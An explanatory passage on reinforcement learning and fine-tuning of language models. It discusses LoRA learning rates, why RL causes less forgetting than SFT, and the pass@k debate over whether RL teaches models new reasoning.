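LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Miahi and Belilovsky found that full RL became unstable above about 0.000005, while Zhu and colleagues tested LoRA at rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001. These rates aren't directly comparable, because LoRA's rate applies to the matrices A and B, whose product BA is added to the weights. Training starts with B at zero and A random. The first Adam step changes each entry of B by about the learning rate η, so each entry of BA becomes a sum of 32 products with random signs. If the entries of A have size 1/64, that sum is about η√32/64, or 0.09η. At the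 same learning rate, LoRA's first step therefore changes each weight about a tenth as much as full fine-tuning's does, unless an extra scaling factor makes up the difference.

Rounding can also affect the best learning rate. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested training that stores the weights only in bfloat16, where small updates are permanently lost to rounding. It reports that the best rate fell to its 32-bit level when values were rounded up or down at random, so that the updates were right on average.

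In LoRA training with GRPO, most of the movement cancels out. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) found that gradients from different steps had a cosine similarity between 0.61 and 0.85 for SFT but close to zero for GRPO. They then trained only 10,000 entries of LoRA's B matrices in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When they chose the entries at random, GRPO raised accuracy on school mathematics problems only from 9.5% to 9.8%. When they chose entries whose gradients had kept a consistent direction in a short test, accuracy reached 64.2%, slightly above the 62.8% from training all the LoRA parameters. The choice mattered much less for SFT. A small, steady part of the gradient therefore seems to produce most of the improvement in RL.

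### Forgetting and distance

Fine-tuning on a new task can damage older abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL caused much less forgetting than SFT at the same accuracy on the new task. To find out why, they trained a small network to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even by naming any digit of the same parity. They then measured how much of its ability to recognise clothes it had lost.

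| Measure of change | Share of the variation in forgetting it explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task | 96% |
| Change in internal activations | 52–55% |
| Change in weights, by three measures | 34–58% |

For language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot.

An example shows why RL tends to keep the KL divergence low. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives the answer "4" a probability of 60%, "8" 20% and the odd digits 20% in total. RL rewards both even answers. If RL only removes the odd digits, the probabilities of "4" and "8" become 75% and 25%, and the KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones, averaged over the new answers, is 0.22. SFT on the label "8" teaches an equally correct answer, but it pushes the probability of "8" towards 100%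 and the divergence towards 1.61.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL converges to whichever correct solution has the smallest divergence of this kind, though only for a simplified class of models. Their experiments suggest that RL's advantage comes from training on the model's own answers. SFT on only the model's correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. In the digit task, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting.

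Evolution strategies may be an exception to this rule. On Countdown, they changed the answers less than GRPO did, but over four tasks they caused more forgetting on MMLU. A random walk can alter abilities that the new task doesn't require, and KL divergence measured on that task would not show the change.

### Answers the model never samples

Training a model on its own answers keeps it close to its starting behaviour but also limits what it can learn. If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, every reward equals the average, so the group contributes nothing to the gradient.

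| Chance that one answer is correct | Chance that a group of eight contains a correct one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% |
| One in a million | 0.0008% |

This limit comes from missing information, as with parity, and a higher learning rate does not remove it.

To see whether RL goes beyond what the original (base) model can do, researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@256 of 99.4%. If RL raises that chance to 80%, pass@1 increases fortyfold, although the base model could already solve almost all the problems given 256 attempts.

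Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL mostly doesn't teach models new reasoning. They found that the base models could already produce the reasoning in the RL-trained models' answers, and that the range of problems a model could solve often shrank during RL. Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's answers, did add new reasoning patterns.

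One reply was that these runs were too short. In a project called ProRL, NVIDIA researchers used RL to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and puzzles. They argued that prolonged RL does expand what a model can solve. Zhu and colleagues found that training had changed 62% and 64% of the weights in the two released versions of the ProRL model, compared with 46% to 55% in three other RL runs from the same starting model.

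Model size and task also matter. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its RL-trained version on competition mathematics as k increased, but a 32-billion-parameter one never did.

Several 2026 studies confirmed the narrowing that Yue and colleagues described. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that GRPO was ahead for small k, but the base model matched or overtook it as k rose to 256. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, because RL can remove those rare successes.

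*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that RL may have taught a model something new even when pass@k falls, because too much training on easy problems can hide gains on hard ones. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during RL. This alone is weak evidence, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. A second experiment is more convincing. When RL used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's, whereas training on easier problems could lower it.

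*Ring-Zero* (2026) found both effects in one run with a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The paper interprets this as the model first discovering solutions and then producing known ones more reliably.

Evidence from model internals is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were negligible early in RL but significant by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL improved arithmetic by changing the final output probabilities, without changing how the model represents its errors internally.

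As of late 2026, the claim that RL cannot take a model beyond its base model's abilities looks too strong, but standard training often does narrow the range of problems a model can solve. It can also be hard to distinguish new abilities from more reliable old ones. If a solution needs four steps and the model gets each one right 3% of the time, the whole solution appears about once in 1.2 million attempts, so RL on that problem alone would almost never receive a reward. If training on easier problems first raises each step to 50%, the solution appears in 6% of attempts. The model can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach, even though training only made each step more reliable.

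This is similar to how a network learns a staircase function, and it makes the choice of training problems important. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Distillation doesn't need a curriculum, because the teacher supplies the answers that the model would almost never produce. But training on answers from elsewhere can pull a model far from its original behaviour, which is when Shenfeld and colleagues found the most forgetting.
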